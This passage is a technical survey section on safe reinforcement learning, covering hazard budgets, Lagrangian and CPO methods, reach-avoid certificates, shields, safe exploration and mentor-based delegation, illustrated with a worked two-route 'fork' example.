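A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. The return lost to these errors is proportional to λ and shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The constant in the proof is so large that, for a classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, the bound on the error rate falls to 1% only after about 320 million examples. The theorem also averages errors over the states the agent visits, so it guarantees little about a rare hazard that is missing from the fear model's training data.

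### A budget for the hazard

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return among the policies whose expected total cost is at most a budget d. If the hazard is a terminal state, entering it has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, then the expected total cost equals the probability of entering the hazard.

That is true only without discounting. Many researchers also discount the cost, as in the definition in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). With a discount factor of 0.95, entering the hazard at step 60 counts as only 0.048, so a policy that does so in every episode stays within a budget of 0.05.

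Suppose the designer at the fork rewards only the goal and accounts for the hazard only in the cost. The short route is then worth 0.855 and the long route 0.774, so an unconstrained agent always takes the short one. With an undiscounted hazard budget of 0.05, the best policy takes the short route half the time, giving a hazard probability of 0.05 and a goal probability of 0.95. The constraint permits this even though a route with no hazard exists, because it limits the hazard probability without requiring the agent to minimize it.

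The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty and learns its size:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and estimate its return and its hazard probability H.
2. Improve the policy for the return minus λH, where λ is called the multiplier.
3. Add η(H − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace any negative result with 0.
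4. Repeat.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and can fall when the agent is under budget.

At the fork, the two routes are equally good when λ is about 0.812. Below that value, the best policy always takes the short route, so H is 0.1 and λ rises. Above it, the best policy always takes the long route, so H is 0 and λ falls. An agent that finds the best policy after each update therefore keeps switching between the routes. It meets the budget only on average over many updates, and a developer who stops training at an arbitrary point may get the short-route policy, which has twice the permitted hazard probability.

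This oscillation is a known weakness. The textbook recommends a correction by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which adjusts the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) using the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the oscillation gets worse when a network learns a separate weight for each state, partly because the network may also give high weights to safe states near hazards.

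A reward error doesn't change the budget, but it can delay when the agent meets it. With η = 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier in the fork example takes about 160 updates to rise from 0 to 0.812. If a fault adds a false bonus of 10 to the short route, the multiplier has to reach about 101, and the agent keeps taking the short route for the roughly 20,000 updates this requires. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that when neural networks represent the policy and the values, the method doesn't guarantee that even the final policy meets the budget.

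*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduces a method, known as CPO, that aims to respect the budget at every update. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet the estimated budget and differ from the current policy by at most a KL divergence of δ. The last condition keeps the estimates reliable, since they come from episodes of the current policy. After an exact update, the expected discounted cost is at most

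d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 54ε. An ε of 0.02 already brings the bound above 1, where it no longer limits a probability. In practice CPO usually does better than this worst case, but the theorem alone can't certify a low hazard probability.

### What an average leaves out

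When cost accumulates over an episode, its average no longer equals the hazard probability. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* considers robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, with a budget of 25. A policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten averages 10, well within budget. A policy that breaks the limit for 25 steps in every episode also meets the budget, even though its hazard probability is 1.

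Limiting the highest cost in an episode would suit a hazard where one large violation is a disaster. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show that the Lagrangian method loses its usual justification under such a limit, because the best penalised solution may differ in value from the best constrained one. They propose a substitute problem whose solution exceeds the limit by at most a chosen ε.

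An average over episodes can also hide a dangerous starting point. If the warehouse vehicle begins one trip in twenty from a certain aisle, a policy that hits a worker on every such trip, and on no others, still meets a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip. *Feasible Actor-Critic* makes the same objection to limits on a percentile of the cost, since those limits also combine all starting states.

Requiring safety from every start can fail because some starts may be hopeless. A car already sliding on ice towards another may crash whatever it does, and then all policies look equally bad in the worst case. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the largest set of starting conditions from which one policy can stay safe. Their algorithm records every condition it has survived, trains a classifier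 to recognise similar ones, and gives extra training to conditions that are unsolved or that the current policy has started to fail. It made over 50% more of the difficult conditions safe than the best earlier method did.

The approach relies on deterministic transitions, where one safe run proves that the agent can stay safe from that starting state. At the fork, nine in ten trips down the short route are safe, so one safe trip doesn't show that the route is safe. The practical algorithm from So and colleagues also has no convergence proof.

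### Values whose sign means success

Adding up rewards or costs creates most of the difficulties with discounting and penalty size. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with maxima and minima. The designer supplies two margins for each state s. The goal margin l(s) is 0 or less in the goal and positive elsewhere, and the hazard margin g(s) is positive in the hazard and 0 or less elsewhere. Low values are good, and the best achievable value satisfies

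V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min V(s′) } }

The inner minimum runs over the states s′ the agent can move to. In a hazard state, the outer maximum keeps the value positive whatever happens later. Elsewhere, the value is 0 or less only if the agent is in the goal or can move to a state from which it can succeed. V(s) is therefore 0 or less exactly when the agent can reach the goal from s without first entering the hazard.

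Q-learning needs a discounted version to be sure of converging. Hsu and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends immediately:

V(s) = γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) }

They prove that, with this discounting, the set of states with values of 0 or less never includes a state from which the agent can't succeed, though it may leave out some from which it can. The set grows as γ increases.

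This example uses margins of 1 and −1 at the fork. The theory covers deterministic transitions, so an imaginary opponent has to choose the outcome of the short route, which gives that route a value of 1. Waiting forever also has a value of 1. The long route has a value of 1 − 2 × 0.95⁶, or about −0.47, which is the lowest of the three, so the agent takes it. At γ = 0.95, any safe route of more than 13 steps would wrongly count as a failure. At γ = 0.9999, which Hsu and colleagues used, the limit is about 6,900 steps.

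The margins replace the reward, and small errors in them don't build up. If every margin is wrong by at most ε, every value is wrong by at most ε, because maxima, minima and weighted averages can't enlarge an error. With summed rewards at γ = 0.95, the error in a value can reach 20ε. A constant offset of 0.06 per step makes an ordinary agent wait at the fork forever, but here it changes each value by at most 0.06, and the long route's value stays well below 0. A large error in a single state is still dangerous, since a margin with the wrong sign can make a hazard look safe or make a state look like a goal when it isn't one.

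In the first test, a particle had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Ordinary training on summed costs did reasonably well with a penalty of 1 but learned much more slowly with a penalty of 0.1. When the obstacles were thin, it produced policies that ran into them. The reach-avoid agent succeeded almost everywhere success was possible. Part of its advantage may come from the discount factor of 0.95 used for the summed costs.

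Neural networks weaken the guarantee. The false-success rate, or how often the network predicted success but the learned policy failed, was 6.6% and 7.9% in two single-car simulations, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% in a pursuit game between two cars. Instead of relying on the network's values, Hsu and colleagues simulate the learned policy before each action, starting from the state that the action would lead to. They allow the action only if the simulated run succeeds. In the single-car simulations, this reduced the false-success rate to 0, as it must when the simulator is accurate.

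In the pursuit game, the simulation also has to predict the other player's moves. Hsu and colleagues took states where the simulated attacker reached its target, then tried 59,049 sequences of moves for the defender. In 33% of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. A successful simulation is therefore weak evidence when a worker or another vehicle may behave differently than in the simulation.

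### Certificates when outcomes are random

Pan and colleagues extend the idea to random transitions with a value that limits the goal probability. They set the hazard margin h to M in the hazard and −M elsewhere, and the goal margin g to −M in the goal and a positive number elsewhere. A policy's value is

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ × expected V(s′) } }

They prove that if V(s) is negative, the policy's probability of reaching the goal from s is at least −V(s)/M. They call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate. If the goal and hazard are final, the certificate also implies that the probability of reaching the hazard is at most 1 + V(s)/M.

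With M = 1 at the fork, the long route's value is −0.95⁶, or about −0.735, and the short route's is 0.95² × (−0.9 + 0.1), or −0.722. The certificates are correct but loose. They guarantee goal probabilities of at least 0.735 and 0.722, while the true ones are 1 and 0.9, and they allow hazard probabilities of up to 0.265 and 0.278. Most of the gap comes from discounting. A route that always succeeds still has a certificate below 0.5 if it takes more than 13 steps.

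To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide the certificate by the average of γ^T over successful episodes, where T is the number of steps to the goal. The estimate is then 1 for the long route, which is correct, and 0.8 for the short route. But this estimate is no longer a certified limit, and their algorithm optimises it, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the policies it produces.

The algorithm minimises a running cost, such as energy, while aiming for at least a probability p of reaching the goal. With p = 0.5 and the same amount of training, it reached the goal in 78.5% of episodes in a navigation task and 88.7% in a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 62.3% and 74.0% for an earlier method. The graded margin g also matters because it gives the agent information before it first reaches the goal. With a simpler equation that rewards only arrival, a hopping robot succeeded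 32% of the time, compared with 94% for the full version.

These rates don't distinguish episodes that hit a hazard from those that ran out of time, so a success rate of 78.5% is consistent with a hazard probability anywhere from 0 to 21.5%.

### Shields

A shield removes the reward from the safety argument entirely. In Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the designer provides a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The model needs no probabilities, only a list of what is possible. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment:

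1. Start with all states that don't break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead, by some possible response of the environment, to a state outside the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the set.

At the fork, the algorithm first rules out the hazard, then the middle of the short route, because the agent may fall into the hazard from there. The shield therefore lets the agent wait or take the long route, but blocks the short one.

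One of their examples shows why the calculation has to include future steps. A tank can hold 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The tank can gain up to 6 litres in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or after it and replace any unsafe choice. In both cases, the hazard guarantee follows by induction, because the agent starts inside the safe set, every allowed action keeps it there, and the set contains no hazard. This proof doesn't depend on the reward or the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds under any reward error, during training and afterwards, as long as the shield stays in place. An agent that receives ordinary rewards for actions the shield replaced may never learn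 to avoid them, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that even punishing such actions doesn't ensure that the final policy avoids them.

The shield also blocks as few actions as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model in which taking that action could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. The shield is still too strict when every useful route carries some risk. For example, if the long route closes, the shield only lets the agent wait.

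### Shields that allow a small risk

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that limits the probability of reaching a hazard to p. The agent starts with a risk budget of p. Before each action, it assigns every possible next state a budget no lower than the smallest hazard probability achievable from that state. The shield accepts a random choice of actions only if the expected next budget is no higher than the current one. Because a hazard state needs a budget of 1, the probability of reaching a hazard can't exceed p.

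With p = 0.05 at the fork, the middle of the short route needs a budget of 0.1 and the long route needs none. The shield therefore lets the agent take the short route with probability up to 0.5. The constrained MDP permits the same policy, but the shield applies the limit to every decision, including those during training.

The calculation depends on the transition probabilities, and chance errors in estimating them from data can break the guarantee. Suppose 100 trial trips down the short route include only five hazards (the probability of five or fewer is about 6%). A shield that uses this estimate calculates a risk of 0.05 and allows the short route every time, so the true hazard probability is 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a confidence interval for each probability and assume the worst value in it. The 95% interval for five hazards in 100 trips goes up to 0.113, so their shield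 allows the short route at most 44% of the time, and the true hazard probability is at most 0.044.

To rule out a hazard that has never occurred in the data, the designer again has to know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest transition probability. If that minimum is 0.1, 36 safe trials of an action are enough to exclude a hidden hazard at 95% confidence, but if it is 0.001, about 3,700 are needed.

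In tests on two versions of each of three small environments, shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce, while the robust shields met it. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With somewhat more samples, the agent earned less reward than it safely could have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, and a policy with a hazard probability of 0.05 gets through 15 episodes without incident 46% of the time, so the theorem supports the guarantee better than these tests do.

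Building a shield is easy when the environment is a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically generates the model of a grid world and calculates, once before training, the lowest possible probability of entering lava. For a real warehouse, someone has to write that model or learn it from data.

### Safe agents that never arrive

None of these hazard limits requires the agent to move, so an agent whose reward wrongly favours waiting fails the task without breaking any safety rule.

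The next table shows this for two faults at the fork with C = 5. One adds a false bonus of 1 to the first step of the short route, and the other adds a false reward of 0.05 for every step of waiting. Each cell gives the goal probability followed by the hazard probability for an agent that exactly maximises the faulty reward within the rule.

| Rule | False bonus on the short route | False reward for waiting |
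|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Hazard probability at most 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Shield that blocks the short route | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Goal probability at least 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0 |
| Shield and goal requirement | 1 / 0 | 0.95 / 0 |

Only a requirement to reach the goal prevents the agent from waiting forever. This requirement also keeps the hazard probability at or below 0.05, so the reward affects only how the agent uses the remaining 5% probability.

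Pan and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied p, the required probability of reaching the goal, for the hopping robot. With p = 0, the robot hardly moved, which minimized its running cost, and it rarely reached the goal. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the goal at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply for little gain. In the same experiments, agents trained by two constrained methods with very strict cost limits became so cautious that they almost never succeeded in some tasks.

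A shield can also make the agent reach the goal if there is a deadline. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction works for any rule whose violation can be detected after a finite number of steps, such as "reach the goal within ten steps". If the agent can wait one step at a time, the shield lets it wait four times and then allows only the long route, whatever the reward for waiting.

### When the costs, labels or model are wrong

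A separate hazard signal can also be faulty. If a detector misses a fraction m of hazard entries, a budget of d permits a true hazard probability of up to d/(1 − m). If it misses half the entries and the budget is 0.05, the agent at the fork may take the short route every time. False alarms instead reduce the probability of reaching the goal. If the detector raises one false alarm per hundred steps, the long route averages 0.06 false alarms per trip, so the agent can take it in only 83% of episodes and has to wait in the rest.

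If each reported cost is known to be within ε of the true cost, lowering the budget to d − Tε keeps the hazard probability at or below d, where T is the largest number of steps in an episode. With T = 10 and d = 0.05, ε must be below 0.005 to leave any budget.

Random noise in the cost matters less if it averages to zero, but learned costs often err in one direction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers costs learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. The standard statistical model for comparisons produces a symmetrical spread of costs, but the true spread may have a long tail of very bad episodes. The learned average can then be within budget while the true average exceeds it, so the agent treats an unsafe policy as safe. The paper proposes a model that favours long-tailed costs.

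Underestimates also arise when the cost signal is correct. An agent seeking actions with low predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost its network underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this by adding a cost based on a memory of past dangers, and reports fewer violations and higher returns in navigation tasks. Adding the same constant to every cost estimate was no substitute, since a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

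An attacker may instead falsify what the agent observes, so that it chooses an action that would be safe in the state it observes but is unsafe in its actual state. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate a policy's cost by assuming that the attacker provokes the highest-cost action it can in every later state. They then apply the budget to this worst-case cost. Across four tasks, the largest reduction in cost under attack was by a factor of about 190. This result doesn't give the remaining probability of reaching a hazard, or show that the method protects a policy whose cost signal is false.

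Separating the hazard signal from the reward helps only if the two don't fail together. If a collision breaks a sensor that supplies both, the short route looks better and free of risk, so the constraint doesn't stop the agent from taking it.

Shields have no budget that a designer could tighten against a wrong label. If the designer forgets to mark a state as hazardous, the shield treats it like any unmarked state. The robust version doesn't help, because its intervals cover only transition probabilities. If the model is wrong and the environment does something it excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won from then on, so the shield allows every action when the agent's situation is least understood. The shield can detect the mismatch, however, so the designer can add a rule for it, such as stopping the vehicle and calling a person.

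## Avoiding hazards while the agent is still learning

A shield can protect an agent starting with its first episode, but only if someone already knows what each action might lead to. Without that knowledge, the agent has to find out by acting, and a guarantee on its final policy does not limit what happens while it is learning.

An agent that can recognise a hazard only by entering it must do so at least once to learn about it, and safe trips are only weak evidence that a route is safe. An agent that takes the short route twenty times has a 12% chance of meeting no hazard. If this happens, it rates the short route above the long one even at C = 5, and it keeps taking the short route until it has entered enough hazards to correct its estimate.

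The risk continues after the agent has learned which route is better, because random exploration still sometimes sends it down the short route. At an exploration rate of 10%, it enters the hazard about three times per 1,000 visits to the fork. Reducing exploration over time lowers this rate. But Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which at the fork means entering the hazard infinitely many times. When the reward is noisy, the agent has to explore for longer, which increases its exposure to the hazard.

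### Traps and the cost of trying everything

These counts apply when another episode follows each hazard, but a robot that drives into a ravine may not get another episode. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the return an agent can earn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, one action earns 1 per step and keeps the agent in the starting state, while the other moves it to a state where it earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. As with the mirror-image environments for corrupted rewards, no first action is safe in both, so however the agent chooses, it enters the trap with probability at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

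Most theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting the lasting damage from earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with episodic guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They consider agents that can't rule out any environment a computer program could simulate, with rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value eventually approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent already in a trap meets it easily. Even so, with probability 1 such an agent either destroys itself or reaches a point after which it no longer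 can, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as driving into the ravine, only n times, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second one it passes up the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
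4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try everything infinitely often. If each try destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to 0.

The third step assumes that the real environment does not keep giving nearly the maximum reward forever. A sensor stuck at its highest reading would violate this assumption, but Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time keep trying everything even in that case.

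An agent can avoid this result by not trying to find the best policy in every environment. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions at each step. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, trying again is worth at most about 0.455. An agent that maximises its expected return therefore stops exploring, and may never learn that the second action has become better.

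Safe exploration thus depends on knowledge that the agent has before it starts.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. The agent starts at a home state with a belief about the transition probabilities, and someone may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. If reaching the goal counts as coming home, always taking the short route at the fork is 0.9-safe, and always taking the long route is 1-safe.

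They show why simpler definitions fail. Marking individual actions as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because an action may be harmless once and fatal if the agent keeps repeating it. Requiring that a way back exists isn't enough either, because the agent can be sure there is a route without knowing which one to take, as when it believes that the way home is equally likely to be up or left. Planning with the average transition probabilities hides this uncertainty.

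Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. They plan with the average transition probabilities but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In their terrain examples, the penalty for a move is 2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's estimated probability that the move is possible, so the penalty is 0 when the outcome is certain. The agent first finds the best policy for returning from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised probability of returning above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step.

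They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. With ordinary exploration, it soon got stuck in a crater. The next table shows how much each setting reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
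| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Caution helped exploration here, since even the strictest setting more than doubled what the rover learned. A constraint of 0.98 based only on average transition probabilities did as badly as no constraint.

The guarantee applies to each new plan, not to the whole exploration. If each of 50 plans carried an independent 2% risk of getting stuck, the rover would get through all of them only 36% of the time. The definition also covers only hazards that stop the agent from returning. A warehouse vehicle that hits a worker can often still drive back, so the designer would have to treat a collision as a state with no return or add a separate limit, which the method allows.

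The reward affects where the agent tries to explore but isn't part of the safety condition. A false reward therefore can't make an unsafe plan satisfy that condition, but it can make the agent take all the risk it is allowed, as it can under a hazard budget.

This separation fails if the agent also uses rewards to infer what its actions do. Moldovan and Abbeel allow beliefs that link rewards to transitions, so that observing one gives information about the other. With such a belief, a false reward could lead the agent to believe that a way back exists.

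### Expanding a known safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, let the agent learn which states are safe without entering the unsafe ones. Each state has a safety value, such as the distance to the nearest worker, which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent knows where each action leads, starts in a small region known to be safe, and can measure the safety value wherever it is. It also knows that this value can change by at most L per metre. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

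1. Use all measurements so far to calculate a confidence interval for the safety value of every state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, provides the intervals.
2. Mark a state as safe if the lower limit at some state in the current safe region, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
3. Keep only those states that the agent can reach from the region and return from through safe states.
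4. Find the states in the new region where a favourable measurement could prove further states safe. Travel by the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval, and measure there.
5. Stop when all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold while exploring and finds every state that it could have proved safe and reached at accuracy ε. If the threshold marks the hazard correctly, the probability of ever entering a hazard in training is therefore at most δ.

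In a simulated 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, the agent explored over 80% of the safely reachable terrain in 525 measurements without attempting an unsafe move. An agent that ignored the need to return got stuck, and agents that ignored slopes or moved at random attempted unsafe climbs. But Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, because the full ones make the agent very cautious. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work under weaker conditions, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

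Noise widens the confidence intervals, so the agent needs more measurements, but it takes them all in states already proved safe. So here, unlike at the fork, noise that averages to zero slows learning without adding hazards.

Bias in the safety sensor breaks the guarantee. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the safety value changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the lower limit on the value at some state is 1, every state within 2 metres is safe. If the sensor reads 0.5 too high, the lower limit becomes 1.5 and the agent accepts states up to 3 metres away, where the true value may be −0.5. The error doesn't build up as the region of accepted states grows, because every new state still has to be close to a state with a high enough reading. A bias of at most b lets the agent into states at most b below the threshold, so a designer who knows b can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold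 by b. If the sensor reads too low, the region stops growing too early and may never include the goal.

If the safety value comes from the reward, any bias in the reward directly affects the safe region. Turchetta and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, by Hans and colleagues, which defines safety as a minimum reward learned from data. If the safety value comes from a separate distance sensor, the bias does not affect the region.

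A typical hazard penalty is also a poor safety value. Suppose the reward is −5 at a hazard and 0 everywhere else, with neighbouring states 1 metre apart. The reward can then change by 5 per metre, so even an exact reading of 0 guarantees only that the next state's reward is at least −5, and the agent could never prove a new state safe. It needs a measurement that changes before it reaches the hazard, such as distance or slope.

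### Asking a mentor

When nothing measurable gives such a warning, an agent can learn from someone who already avoids the hazard. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, whose action then counts as the agent's own. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap and must take a best long-term action with probability greater than some ε. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which combines a set of transition probabilities with an advisor's policy:

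1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

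Suppose the advisor at the fork takes the long route half the time and waits otherwise. The first time the advisor takes the long route, the agent rules out every hypothesis in which the advisor never takes it. The agent can then take that route itself. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, it never takes the short route, so it learns without entering the hazard.

Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the largest possible return, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. Entering a trap early loses the agent a fixed share of the return, so the probability of this must also shrink towards 0.

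The theorem assumes a known reward function that is the same in every hypothesis, and it defines traps by lost reward. Suppose a collision breaks the sensor, and it reports the maximum reward forever. By this definition the collision is no longer a trap, and the best policy for the faulty reward is to crash. A sensible advisor never crashes, so the theorem's assumptions fail. The check in step 2 would still stop the agent from crashing on its own, but the agent would delegate whenever it would otherwise crash, and the limit on delegations would no longer hold.

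An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows corrupt states, in which both the reward and the advisor become unreliable, and requires the advisor to behave well only outside them. The agent plans as if each corrupt state were inescapable and had a reward of 0, so it tries never to enter one. The agent's hypotheses must include the correct account of which states are corrupt, and the advisor must already know how to avoid them. The post describes the requirement on the advisor as unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that they can avoid any catastrophe.

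*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) requires much weaker assumptions about the mentor. The agent selects its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. For example, if the agent gives 97% probability to a model in which a new route is safe and 3% to one in which it is disastrous, then at β = 0.95 it considers only the first model and may take the route. At β = 0.99 it must also consider the second model, so it avoids the route.

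Such an agent would rarely explore, so it asks the mentor for help. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it asks the mentor to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to 0.

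Their safety theorem covers any event in a class that the designer chooses in advance. By setting β close enough to 1, the designer can make it as likely as they want that the agent never causes such an event before the mentor does. The designer doesn't have to describe each event, so the theorem also covers hazards in the class that nobody has thought of. But once the mentor has caused a collision, the theorem no longer rules out collisions by the agent.

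This protection holds even if the reward is wrong, as long as the agent's models include the true environment with its faulty sensor. The performance guarantee is more fragile because it compares observed rewards, so an agent could match the mentor's observed return by collecting false rewards without reaching the goal. The proof also assumes that observed rewards stay above some positive minimum, so a sensor that keeps reporting 0 could leave the agent asking for help indefinitely.

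The main obstacle is that exact calculation is intractable for the very general sets of models the theorem covers, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. They also explain that a mentor who acts may protect the agent better than one who only watches and intervenes, because a person might never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise when an agent begins one.

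### Keeping every training policy within a limit

Other methods accept some risk in every episode but keep it below a limit throughout training. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can do this while balancing several rewards, such as speed and energy use. The agent starts with one policy and knows its expected cost, which is strictly below the limit.

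In each episode, the algorithm proposes a new policy and calculates the highest expected cost that is consistent with the data so far. If this exceeds the limit τ, the agent makes one random choice before the episode starts. It runs the known safe policy with probability

ψ = (highest possible cost − τ) / (highest possible cost − cost of the safe policy)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most τ, provided that the true costs and transition probabilities lie within the confidence limits.

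At the fork, suppose the safe policy is to wait, the hazard limit is 0.05, and the new policy always takes the short route. The agent can try the short route more often as its data improve:

| Highest possible hazard probability of the short route | Share of episodes on the short route | Actual hazard probability per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 5% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.025 |
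| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy and every policy the agent runs in training stay within the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, but the agent can still enter hazards. With a limit of 0.05, it could enter the hazard 500 times in 10,000 episodes without breaking the constraint.

The limit τ can't be 0, because the safe policy's cost has to be strictly below it. A small limit also loosens the bound on lost performance, which shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes but contains a term proportional to 1/(τ − cost of the safe policy)². If the safe policy's cost is 0, reducing τ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes this term 2,500 times larger, and offsetting that increase takes about six million times as many episodes. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

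Li and colleagues also cover the case where the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost. The agent first runs that policy until the data show that the cost is low enough. For a constraint on a single step, a margin of 0.05, a million episodes and a failure probability of 0.05, their formula allows up to about 58,000 episodes for this stage, all within the limit.

If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to search for one and may break the limit while searching. The total violation is called "constant" because it doesn't grow with the length of later training, but it can be enormous. For H steps, S states, A actions and a safety margin of ρ, a number of episodes proportional to H⁴S²A/ρ², plus a smaller term, is enough for the search. For the fork's long route and a margin of 0.05, this is about 126 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

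The safety proof uses estimates of costs and transitions but not of rewards, so even a large false reward can't raise a policy's hazard probability above the limit. But it can keep that probability near the limit when a safer policy would be better.

A second algorithm by Li and colleagues prevents false rewards from drawing the agent towards the hazard while it explores. It directs the agent towards rarely visited states and actions, whatever rewards it observes there, and uses the rewards only afterwards to plan a policy from the collected data. A designer who later finds a fault in the rewards could also correct the recorded values and plan again without collecting new data.

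### When someone else influences the outcome

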